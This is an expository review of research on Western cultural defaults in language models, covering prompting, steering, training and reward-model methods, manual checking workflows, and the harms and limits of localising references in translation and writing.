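Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated their questions with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Better models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes were American answers. The number of American answers can fall even as their share rises. For example, 6 American answers among 30 mistakes is 20%, while 4 among 10 is 40%. Still, if models gave the American answer only as a guess when they lacked the relevant information, its share of mistakes should not grow as models improve.

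## What reduces the default, and what does it cost?

A clearer instruction may be enough to get a model to use a local reference it already knows. Wang and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT in 2023 with two new versions of their request for ten holidays, songs or other items. One began "In the culture of" and named the language. The other told ChatGPT to consider the culture associated with the language of the request, without naming the language.

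Naming the culture raised the average In-Culture Score outside English from 1.4 to 9.9 out of 10. The vaguer request lowered it to 1.1, and lowered the English score from 7.3 to 2.0. Wang and colleagues report that ChatGPT always replied to the vaguer request that, as a language model, it had no specific culture. It seems to have processed the request as a question about itself, which newer models may be less likely to do.

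The score of 9.9 includes points for Chinese festivals that are not public holidays. When Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for ten public holidays and named Chinese culture, its list included the Lantern Festival, Qixi, the Double Ninth Festival and the Winter Solstice, none of which is a public holiday in mainland China. It omitted Labour Day, which is one. Naming the culture removed Thanksgiving but created a smaller problem, because it pushed the list towards traditional festivals and away from the days when people are off work.

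### Closer survey answers

Naming the culture had less effect on values. Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT in five languages other than English, using a political quiz and the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family and authority. They measured how far its answers were from those of people in the matching culture. Naming the culture reduced the average distance from 0.39 to 0.24 on the survey and from 0.25 to 0.15 on the quiz. The answers were still closer to those of English speakers, at distances of 0.12 and 0.11.

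Other researchers have since tried this "cultural prompting" on newer models. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a 24-question survey about work and social life, with and without an instruction naming one of six countries. With the instruction, seven models' answers moved closer overall to those of people in the countries named. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance from those people's answers fell from 1,037 points to 792, a 24% drop, although the paper gives 31%. Llama 3.1's answers moved further away for five of the six countries.

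When the instruction named France, every model's answers were closer to American answers than to French ones. As a group, the models' answers were also 14% further from the French answers than when the instruction named no country.

Luther and Brown also ran a companion study of China and the United States. Naming China in an English prompt cut the distance to Chinese answers by 29.8%, but the answers from GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models were still not close to the Chinese ones. Naming China in a Chinese prompt cut the distance by only a further 7.5%, partly because switching to Chinese had already brought the answers closer.

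None of these surveys measures cultural references. A model could match Japanese opinions about obeying a manager and still put a turkey in a story set in Osaka. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that better-matched survey answers don't guarantee appropriate open-ended writing, and finds that the gains depend strongly on the prompt's wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the survey method itself. It reports that a model with extra training on Arabic text gave no usable position on a map of world values, and it attributes much of the apparent Western bias to the short English survey that researchers use. The lists of holidays and songs are therefore better evidence for a translator than any of the survey results.

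### More local stories, but more alike

Veselovsky and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of naming a country in the prompt, and compared this with steering, which changes the model's internal activity instead. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer to their multiple-choice questions.

| Type of question | No country named | Steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
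| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| People's names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Cultural questions written by another model | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench, an existing test | 75% | 77% | 86% |

Naming the country worked best on all four types, but it also made the short stories from all five models more alike. The researchers gave each model 24 story prompts, ran each prompt 30 times, and measured how similar the stories were in meaning. The average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o.

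Some of this is unavoidable, since thirty stories set in Turkey will share place names and food. But an LLM also judged the stories more stereotyped when the prompt named the country, though nobody from those countries checked its judgments. In the adaptations of *Friends* for India, more localisation was also weakly linked to more stereotyping, and the adapted maths problems reused the same few names.

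Steering avoided most of the repetition caused by naming the country. Across five languages, the average similarity of Gemma's stories was 0.331 with no country named, 0.338 with steering and 0.372 with the country named. Khanuja and colleagues used a different form of steering on the same model and also found an advantage over naming the country. A judge considered the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and the prompted text more faithful in 24%. The steered text had the rarer references in 53% and the prompted text in 17%. In stories about Pakistan, for example, this might mean fewer mentions of biryani and more of dishes known mainly to Pakistanis.

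For Egypt and Israel, steering worked well only when the prompt also named the country. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so for now it's an option for developers but not for people using an ordinary chatbot. The evidence comes mainly from one small model released in 2024.

### Giving examples

A user can also give the model examples of local references. In the Arabic fill-in-the-blank test by Naous and colleagues, providing a few randomly chosen Arab items of the right type lowered most models' bias scores, while adding the label "[Arab]" had little effect.

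The label had little effect in the Arabic test, yet naming the culture was enough for ChatGPT to produce near-perfect lists. Differences between the models may explain this. Many of the models in the Arabic test only continue or complete text, so a bare label in brackets gives them little instruction, whereas ChatGPT's developers had trained it to follow requests such as "In the culture of". Someone using a current chatbot can probably just name the readers in a plain sentence, and add examples if the first draft is still too American.

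The choice of examples matters because a model may imitate them too closely. The parathas in Sahoo and colleagues' prompt may have skewed the adaptations for India towards northern food. Three examples from different regions would be safer than three from Punjab. The Arabic test doesn't show whether examples reduce variety, because its models ranked ready-made options instead of writing their own.

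### Describing the reader and the purpose

A prompt can describe the person who will read the text as well as the country. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, tested this on five workplace emails from an American employee to a supervisor. The employee asks for more time, turns down an evening event, disagrees about a deadline, apologises for wrong data and says thank you. GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese with three prompts:

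- The plain prompt asked only for a translation.
- The audience prompt told GPT-4.5 to act as a translator who knows Japanese business etiquette. It explained that an American was writing to a Japanese superior and asked for a polite, natural tone.
- The etiquette prompt added rules about titles, opening phrases, apologies and indirect refusals.

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the supervisor's first name and added a polite ending such as *-san*, which is still too familiar for a Japanese office. The audience prompt produced surnames, and the etiquette prompt produced surnames with job titles. Fifty native speakers of Japanese then rated all 15 translations on scales from 1 to 7.

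| Prompt | Appropriate tone | Willingness to do what the email asks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Audience | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Both longer prompts improved the tone by a statistically significant margin, but only the etiquette prompt significantly increased willingness to comply. The two longer prompts did not differ significantly from each other. The gains are small, partly because the plain translations already scored well. Tenzer and colleagues expect short prompts to work less well for languages with less training text.

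They conclude that users can get a noticeably better translation by adding one line about the reader. But their audience prompt also mentioned etiquette, politeness and natural Japanese, so the experiment didn't test a line about the reader by itself. It also measured tone, and none of the results concern holidays or food. In Yuan and colleagues' test on novels, telling models to suit the reader barely changed the score for cultural adaptation.

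This kind of adaptation can change an email's meaning. In one email, the American asks for two more days because a dashboard that a colleague maintains is out of date. With the etiquette prompt, GPT-4.5 added the phrase "my failure to check properly", although the sender never admitted failing to check anything. Tenzer and colleagues treat the phrase as suitable Japanese modesty, and a Japanese reader may well take it that way. But someone who can't read Japanese wouldn't know that the translation included this admission, and the raters couldn't catch the change because they didn't see the English.

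Tenzer and colleagues suggest that translation tools offer a menu of cultural profiles, such as "Japanese workplace". This would stop a model from guessing the reader's culture from the language alone. But profiles can stereotype people. The "Japanese workplace" profile might impose formal address on a young Tokyo start-up where colleagues use first names, and a "Pakistan" profile might replace Christmas with Eid in a story about a Christian family in Lahore.

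### Changing the training

A developer could try to fix the default for all users, including those who never mention a culture. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with ERNIE Bot, a model from the Chinese company Baidu that was trained on comparable amounts of Chinese text and general web text. In Chinese, ERNIE scored 7.6 on the lists and GPT-4 scored 1.8. In English, ERNIE scored 6.0 and GPT-4 7.5.

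The difference between ChatGPT and ERNIE in Chinese is very large, but the two models differ in much more than their training text. Coming from China isn't enough to rid a model of the Western default either, since the DeepSeek models' survey answers were closer to American ones. Naming the culture reduced the default in ChatGPT's lists more than ERNIE's training did in its Chinese lists, and it takes almost no effort.

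Wang and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that ERNIE did better than prompting on values. On the World Values Survey, ERNIE and prompted ChatGPT were both 0.24 from the human answers. ERNIE was closer on the political quiz, at 0.10 compared with 0.15. However, ERNIE's figures are for Chinese alone, while ChatGPT's are averages over five languages.

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, changed a model's training directly and compared it before and after. They trained small add-ons to four open models using pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair points to a culture, such as a request for a typical Korean dessert drink. The other, about drinking something alone at home, doesn't. For both sentences, the model scores the same two options, for instance *sikhye*, a sweet Korean rice drink, and espresso. Training reduces two penalties:

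> with a cultural clue: −log σ((local score − other score) / τ)
>
> without one: ((local score − other score) / κ)²

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ and κ are constants that set the scale. The first penalty shrinks as the score for *sikhye* rises above the score for espresso. The second is smallest when the two scores are equal. A model can't keep both penalties small by always preferring Korean drinks, so it has to use the sentence to determine when to prefer them.

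In sentences with a clue, the average Cultural Bias Score across four models and ten languages fell from 43 to 24. In neutral sentences it was 50.2, almost exactly balanced. Lee and colleagues ran five general tests on one of the models, and its scores fell by less than 0.4 points. Their bias scores correct for how common each item is, so they aren't comparable with those of Naous and colleagues.

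The neutral sentences were needed to detect a flaw in BiasEdit, an older method for removing bias. It cut Llama 3.1 8B's score for Korean from 47 to 21 in sentences with a clue, but also from 49 to 22 in neutral sentences, because the model had learned to prefer Korean items everywhere.

The training helped some languages more than others. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell by 31.8 points for Korean, Japanese and Chinese, but by only 17.1 for five South Asian languages, including Urdu. All the tests had the model compare a local item with a Western one as candidates for a single gap, so they don't show whether the trained model would write a better story or replace Thanksgiving in a text full of other American details.

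Developers can also change which answers they reward. In later training, a program called a reward model often scores a language model's answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which a reward model picks the most culturally appropriate of four answers. The test covers ten cultures, and the best reward model was right 76.5% of the time.

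The researchers then edited some answers. Some edits changed the cultural content but kept its label, while others removed the label, reworded the answer or translated it. The best reward models' scores changed most when the content changed, while weaker models' scores changed more with the label or the wording. Training with a weak reward model could therefore encourage phrases like "traditional Pakistani sweets", which name a culture without showing much knowledge of it, and might even reward an Easter custom relabelled as part of Eid, such as an egg hunt.

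Zhang and colleagues reduced this weakness by training a reward model to write down criteria suited to the culture before choosing an answer. On Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, a small model's accuracy rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. Another method reached 75.5% after comparable training, so much of the gain probably came from the training data. Language models trained with reward models that did well on the test also tended to score higher on cultural knowledge. The researchers didn't test whether those language models stopped inserting Western references.

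*Retrieval-Enhanced Cultural Evaluation for Social Media Translation Training* (2026) applies the same idea to translation. Its judge model was trained on 300,000 posts with translations, 100,000 of them scored by people and the rest by Google's Gemini. It can look up unfamiliar references before scoring, and its scores then help train a translation model. The method therefore relies partly on Gemini's ratings of what suits a culture, although a second round of training used only human scores.

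### Checking by hand

A publisher or teacher can't retrain a model, but can divide the work so that a person makes the cultural decisions:

1. Write down who the readers are and what the text is for.
2. Mark every cultural reference, including units, school years and manners.
3. Decide whether to keep, explain or replace each one, and note what it does in the text.
4. Give the model the text and the list of decisions, and ask for a draft.
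5. Ask a reader from the target community to check the whole draft, and someone who knows both languages to compare it with the original.
6. If there are several texts, count the names, dishes and festivals across all of them.

For the sentence about Emily's grandmother, the decisions depend on what the Pakistani publisher wants.

| Reference | In a book about life in America | In an arithmetic exercise |
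|---|---|---|
| Emily | Keep | Replace with "Amina" |
| Forty dollars | Keep, and give the amount in rupees | Replace with eleven thousand rupees |
| A turkey | Keep | Replace with mutton |
| Two pumpkin pies | Explain that they are a sweet dish | Replace with two boxes of sweets |
| Thanksgiving | Explain that it is an American holiday | Replace with Eid |

Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure against a simple prompt, but some evidence supports several of its steps. Kabir and colleagues found that models miss too much, especially etiquette, which supports having people do the marking. Human-checked notes on difficult references also help, as they did with the Soviet film lines. Miao and colleagues found that models chose units better when told to work out the user's background first, which supports settling the audience at the start.

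The evidence for having people check the result is less direct. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) reports that automatic scores based on similar wording systematically favour the worst translations of social media posts. A person who knows the culture should do better, but one reader may not be enough. Japanese students and professors disagreed about how readable the published translation of *Dream of the Red Chamber* was. Similarly, a reader from Karachi may not know what is ordinary in Quetta. Detailed checking is also slow. Tenzer and colleagues' two coders spent about 50 hours on 20 short emails, though a publisher wouldn't need to label every polite phrase.

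The choice to keep, explain or replace a reference is based more on translators' reasoning than on experiments. Noting what a reference does in the text is still worthwhile. For the Easter problem, a note such as "eggs: something to count" would let the model drop the egg hunt as long as it kept the numbers.

A reviewer would reliably find the repeated names only by counting across texts, since a single worksheet that uses the name Amina once looks fine. The reviewer can then give the model a list of names it has already used, much as *Culinary Crossroads* does with recipes. A spreadsheet would be enough for a set of fifty problems.

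## Who is harmed, and when is a Western reference acceptable?

Researchers discuss several different harms as Western bias. An AI tool may work less well for people outside the West, it may portray them in a distorted or demeaning way, or its users may gradually come to write alike, which reduces cultural variety. A model can cause one of these harms without the others. For example, it may overlook the name of a Moroccan town without demeaning anyone, or write a fluent but stereotyped story about a poor Arab family.

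### Worse service

Software that searches or sorts news reports often begins by picking out the names of people and places. Naous and colleagues tested how well models do this on about 5,700 Arabic sentences, which they made by putting Arab and Western names into the same gaps. They scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses a name or marks a word that isn't one. Most models did better on Western names, by up to 20 points for places and about 5 for people.

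All the sentences had an Arab setting, which should have made the Arab names easier to recognise. When Naous and Xu later tested a newer model in both languages, the gap nearly disappeared in English. This fault therefore mainly affects people who use the models in Arabic, such as someone who searches for news of their town and misses some of it.

A chatbot should also solve arithmetic problems as reliably for a pupil in Lahore who asks about rupees as for a pupil in Ohio who asks about dollars. Three groups of researchers have tested this by rewriting problems from GSM8K, the American collection that Suchdev and Lovato also used, and having models solve both the original and rewritten versions.

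In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025) replaced names, foods, places and other details in 1,198 math problems to suit Pakistan, Somalia, Haiti, Moldova, Suriname and Solomon Islands. They kept the problems in English and left the numbers unchanged. *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* covers English versions for India, China, Japan, Korea and Africa. In *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*, Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026) had translators put 250 problems into standard Arabic and five dialects, then made a second set with local names, places and currencies.

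| Rewritten versions | Models | Largest drop on one version | Most stable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six countries, in English | 14 | 5.9 points (Llama 3.1 8B) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost as little as 0.3 points |
| Five cultures, in English | 6 | 13 points (Llama 3.1 8B, African version) | Gemma 3 27B gained 1.3 points on the Chinese version |
| Six kinds of Arabic | 11 | 13.2 points (Jais 2 8B, Egyptian dialect) | Gemma 4 26B lost 0.2 points on average |

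Small models lost the most accuracy. GPT-5.4 answered 89.1% of the translated Arabic problems correctly and 89.7% of the localised ones, so someone using a current commercial chatbot would probably notice no difference.

Even the larger drops may have little to do with culture. GSM8K was probably in the models' training data, as Karim and colleagues acknowledge, so any rewriting could lower their scores. A fair comparison would also include problems rewritten with different American names. In an example from *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, Mixtral correctly calculated how long Jim spends on television and reading, but failed when the character became Rohan, Musa, Li, Sujin or Ken. Only the name seems to have changed, so an unfamiliar custom can't explain the errors.

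Some of the rewritten problems are also strange. In one American problem, Lisa and Peter sell boxes of chocolate bars door to door, but in the Pakistani version, Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell boxes of sai bhaji, a Sindhi dish of spinach and lentils. Karim and colleagues also report that models miscalculated when *jija* replaced "wife", and they attribute this to the models' poor grasp of non-Western families. But *jija* means a sister's husband, so the swap changes the relationship in the problem. Other errors do look cultural. Some models treated 0.1 Haitian gourdes as a whole gourde, though they handled 0.1 dollars correctly.

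In the Arabic study, the localised problems also used different digits, except in Moroccan Arabic. Scores fell by 3.3 points in standard Arabic and Egyptian, but by 0.5 in Moroccan. The published example in standard Arabic keeps Toulouse and dollars, which suggests that the digits caused part of the drop. However, Abo Mokh and colleagues found only slight effects when they changed one kind of detail at a time.

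Dialect mattered much more than names and places. On the plain translations, the models averaged 70% in standard Arabic and 55% in Moroccan Arabic. A pupil in Marrakech would gain more from a model that handled Moroccan Arabic well than from one that handled Moroccan and Western references equally well.

### Tests that begin in English

Developers may not notice that a model serves some users worse if they test it only on text translated from English. People made FLORES, a widely used translation test, by translating English sentences into many other languages. The Hindi sentences that a model translates into English are therefore about subjects that English-language writers chose. Text by Hindi speakers would more often mention Indian people, towns and institutions.

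In *CULTIVAR*, Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They chose 200 FLORES sentences with at least two names each and had GPT-5.5 rewrite them for 27 combinations of language and place, keeping the sentence structure where possible. Someone who knew the language and had lived in the place then accepted, edited or undid each change. Finally, 32 open models translated the original and rewritten sentences into English.

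The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. They rewrote the Hindi and Chinese sentences for several countries, so different content can be compared in the same language.

| Source language | Content about | Change in BLEU from the original sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | United States | +1.38 |
| Hindi | India | +1.00 |
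| Hindi | Germany | −0.28 |
| Chinese | United States | +0.92 |
| Chinese | United Kingdom | −1.03 |
| Chinese | China | −1.51 |
| Chinese | Singapore | −4.29 |

The models did best with American content in both languages, but this advantage looks specific to American content rather than Western content in general. A Chinese speaker who checked translations by ten models found 199 errors in the American content, 277 in the Chinese and 279 in the British. The Chinese total includes 54 mistakes in writing Chinese names in Latin letters, a difficulty that British and American names don't pose. Errors with numbers and units, some of which involved British pounds, were also rarest in the American content.

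The original test, FLORES, was less misleading than these figures might suggest. Local content lowered the models' BLEU scores by only about half a point on average and raised them for some places, including Madagascar. The two tests also ranked the models in nearly the same order. The exceptions were Aya Expanse 8B and Seed-X 7B, which lost about 9 and 10 points. Both had beaten much larger models on FLORES, so a developer who relied on that test would have overestimated them. Chen and colleagues suspect that the two models were fitted too closely to sentences like those in FLORES.

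The models seldom restored the original content when translating the rewritten sentences. Words that appeared only in the original reference translations came up about 1% of the time. The models sometimes handled local names badly, but there is little sign that they replaced these with names from the English test.

### Poor families and negative reviews

When Naous and colleagues asked for stories in Arabic, models tended to make characters with Arab names poorer than those with Western names. Both GPT-4 and Jais, a model built for Arabic and English, did this, so a focus on Arabic doesn't prevent the problem. Adjectives suggesting dominance were more typical of stories about Arab men, and those suggesting kindness were more typical of stories about Arab women. Western characters were more often likeable or high-status.

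The researchers compared how often each adjective appeared in the two sets of stories, took the 50 most typical of each set, and picked out those that matched stereotypes described in earlier research. This shows how the stories differ, but not what share of them is stereotyped. A comparison with stories by Arab authors would help, since they also write about poor families. Still, changing only the name changed the character's likely circumstances. In an adapted story, the same tendency could make Amina's grandmother poor when Emily's was well off, and counting holidays or dishes would not reveal this.

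Naous and colleagues also put Arab and Western items into the same sentences, about 12,000 with each, and had models classify them as positive or negative. Nearly all the models mislabeled positive sentences as negative more often when the sentences contained Arab items. The effect is small, since overall F1 scores barely differed. Some of these errors may come from confusion rather than prejudice, because many Arab names are also everyday words. But if a company used such a model to sort reviews, either kind of error could hurt an Arab restaurant.

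### Sushi, Christmas and the boss's email

The best evidence on variety comes from an experiment in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, celebrity, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

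The researchers randomly assigned participants to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. The 36 Indians and 29 Americans who got suggestions saw up to ten words at a time as they typed, and could press a key to accept them. GPT-4o's instructions included the topic but no country. The first food it suggested to the Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. In an earlier trial, telling GPT-4o to "Give American suggestions" had made no apparent difference, because its suggestions were already Western until the writer mentioned something Indian.

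| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a program identified the writer's country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, for the emails alone | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who wrote about an Indian celebrity | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |
| Indians who wrote about Christmas | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |
| Indians who wrote about sushi | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |

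The suggestions clearly affected style. The program performed worst on the emails, which contain few foods or festivals that could identify the writer. The evidence that the suggestions changed which references people chose is much weaker. The share of Indians who chose Christmas hardly changed, and three essays about sushi could be due to chance.

The convergence was also only partly towards the West. Texts became more alike within each country too, which suggests that GPT-4o made everyone's writing more uniform. To find the direction, Agarwal and colleagues compared writers who received suggestions in one country with writers who received none in the other. The suggestions brought Indians' writing closer to that of unassisted Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing closer to that of unassisted Indians by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and the statistical tests overstate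 how certain the results are because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although the same 118 people wrote all the essays.

Agarwal and colleagues' examples show what a writer might lose by using AI. One Indian writer, working without AI, described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Lakshmi and honour cows. Another, using AI, called it a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would fit almost any holiday, though this essay did mention lamps and fireworks. An unassisted essay on biryani described the Malabar style and its accompanying pickle and chutney, while an assisted one praised "rich flavors and spices". The researchers say that such phrases make Indian food sound exotic, although it was the unassisted writer who called nutmeg an exotic ingredient.

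The suggestions also saved both groups time. Indians finished 35% faster with them and Americans 30% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. But Indians accepted more suggestions and gained less speed from each one.

A single sitting can't show a gradual loss of variety. To detect one, researchers would have to follow people for months and check whether they kept writing the same way after the suggestions stopped.

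### What happens to pupils and other readers?

Most of these studies measure texts, and a bad text doesn't always do harm. When a model fails to solve a Pakistani version of a maths problem, we can't infer whether a Pakistani child would fail too. Native speakers rated how well the translated marketing emails read, but nobody checked whether a misplaced holiday lost the company a sale.

Suchdev and Lovato give two reasons to expect harm to pupils. Children who have to work out an unfamiliar setting have less attention left for the mathematics, and they may feel that the lesson wasn't written for them if a problem is about somebody else's world. They cite a 2026 study by Ntumi and colleagues in which unfamiliar settings in word problems increased mental effort, while familiar ones improved clarity and engagement. That supports adapting problems, but it doesn't show whether a model's adaptations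 help. An egg hunt at Eid might confuse a child more than one at Easter, or the child might solve the problem without being distracted by the setting.

A classroom trial would be more informative than the survey that Suchdev and Lovato plan. Researchers could give pupils in Karachi the American problems, a model's versions or a local teacher's versions, and compare how many each group solved.

Teachers are already using AI without waiting for such a trial. The OECD's *Teaching for today's world* reports that about one in three teachers in its mostly rich member countries had used AI in their work by 2024. Of those, 64% had used it to produce lesson plans or activities, which is roughly a fifth of all teachers. Use ranged from about 75% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under 20% in France and Japan. The survey covered 280,000 educators in 55 education systems, according to *Results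 from TALIS 2024*, but the published figures don't show how many teachers had used AI to adapt foreign material.

India uses AI translation on a national scale. The Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence for Culture and Languages* (2026) describes Anuvadini, a government platform that translates textbooks and other academic material into Indian languages. NCERT, the council that writes India's national school textbooks, has a project to translate them into 22 languages (*Translation Cell*). The education news site Careers360 reports that Anuvadini is translating all of these textbooks.

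These books are a poor example of the risk from American sources, because Indian authors wrote them for Indian pupils. They contain few American references, such as Thanksgiving, for a model to retain. The greater danger may be that a child in a small language community gets a book full of references from Delhi, even if the translation is perfect.

Suchdev and Lovato report that UNESCO, in its 2023 guidance on AI in education, warned of a threat to "linguistic and cultural diversities". In the same document, UNESCO noted that fewer than 10% of educational institutions had formal guidance on AI. Suchdev and Lovato still oppose keeping these tools out of schools. Teachers in poorly funded schools have little time to adapt material by hand. Suchdev and Lovato want someone who knows the community to review each text, though they admit that reviewers are less likely to look for mistakes in fluent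 writing.

### When a Western reference belongs

Many Western items are also part of everyday life outside the West. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI chose Christmas as their favourite festival, and 11 didn't choose an Indian celebrity. Counting these answers as signs of Western influence would treat people's own tastes as errors. The chocolate bars in the American maths problem didn't need replacing with sai bhaji either, because Pakistani children eat chocolate, and chocolate comes in boxes while sai bhaji doesn't.

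A local reference can also do more harm than a foreign one. In the Indian version of *Friends*, the man known for wine became "the IT guy". A reader may find an American character who drinks wine unremarkable, but be insulted by an Indian character whose only trait is that he works in IT. Replacing every Western detail means choosing a local one each time, and each choice could introduce a stereotype.

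Some readers choose a book because it is foreign. A Japanese reader of *The Great Gatsby* presumably wants to read about rich Americans in the 1920s, and a version set in Osaka would be a different novel. Similarly, the professors who rated translations of *Dream of the Red Chamber* accepted some difficulty so that the Chinese classic would still feel Chinese.

A Hindi speaker in Berlin needs different references from one in Delhi, which complicates any rule based on language. In the *CULTIVAR* project, GPT-5.5 rewrote 200 sentences for Hindi speakers in the United States, and the annotator restored the original in 34 cases, far more than for any other place. Many of the originals may already have suited someone living there. For Hindi speakers in Germany, the annotator edited 198 of the 200 rewritten sentences. Only one person checked each set, so some of these results may reflect personal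 habit.

### Purpose, audience and consent

The purpose of a text limits what anyone may change, and a contract or news report allows far fewer changes than an arithmetic exercise. For texts between these extremes, it helps to ask whether the reader is supposed to learn about the foreign thing or just follow the text that mentions it.

Whether a reference needs explaining or adapting depends on what its particular readers know and want, which their language and nationality don't fully determine. A Hindu household in Ohio needs no explanation of Diwali, though a local newspaper might add a few words for its other readers.

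Consent matters because several people have a stake in the wording. An author may be happy to have a story translated but not moved to another country. Readers who think they are getting the author's words should be told if someone has replaced the holidays and the food. And a person who writes with AI suggestions should be able to say whose references they want. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, this is harder when the model is built into another program, because the user can't give it instructions. A chatbot user can ask for Indian examples, but the Indian participants in the experiment could only keep typing until the suggestion of pizza disappeared.

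Suppose a clinic in Ohio wants to translate a leaflet about diabetes and holiday meals for its Urdu-speaking patients. A model that treats Urdu as a sign that the readers live in Pakistan might replace Thanksgiving with Eid. But the leaflet is meant to help patients with the meals they will eat, and some of them will have turkey and pumpkin pie in November. Others will want advice only for Eid, and many will want it for both. The clinic can ask its patients which holidays the leaflet should cover.
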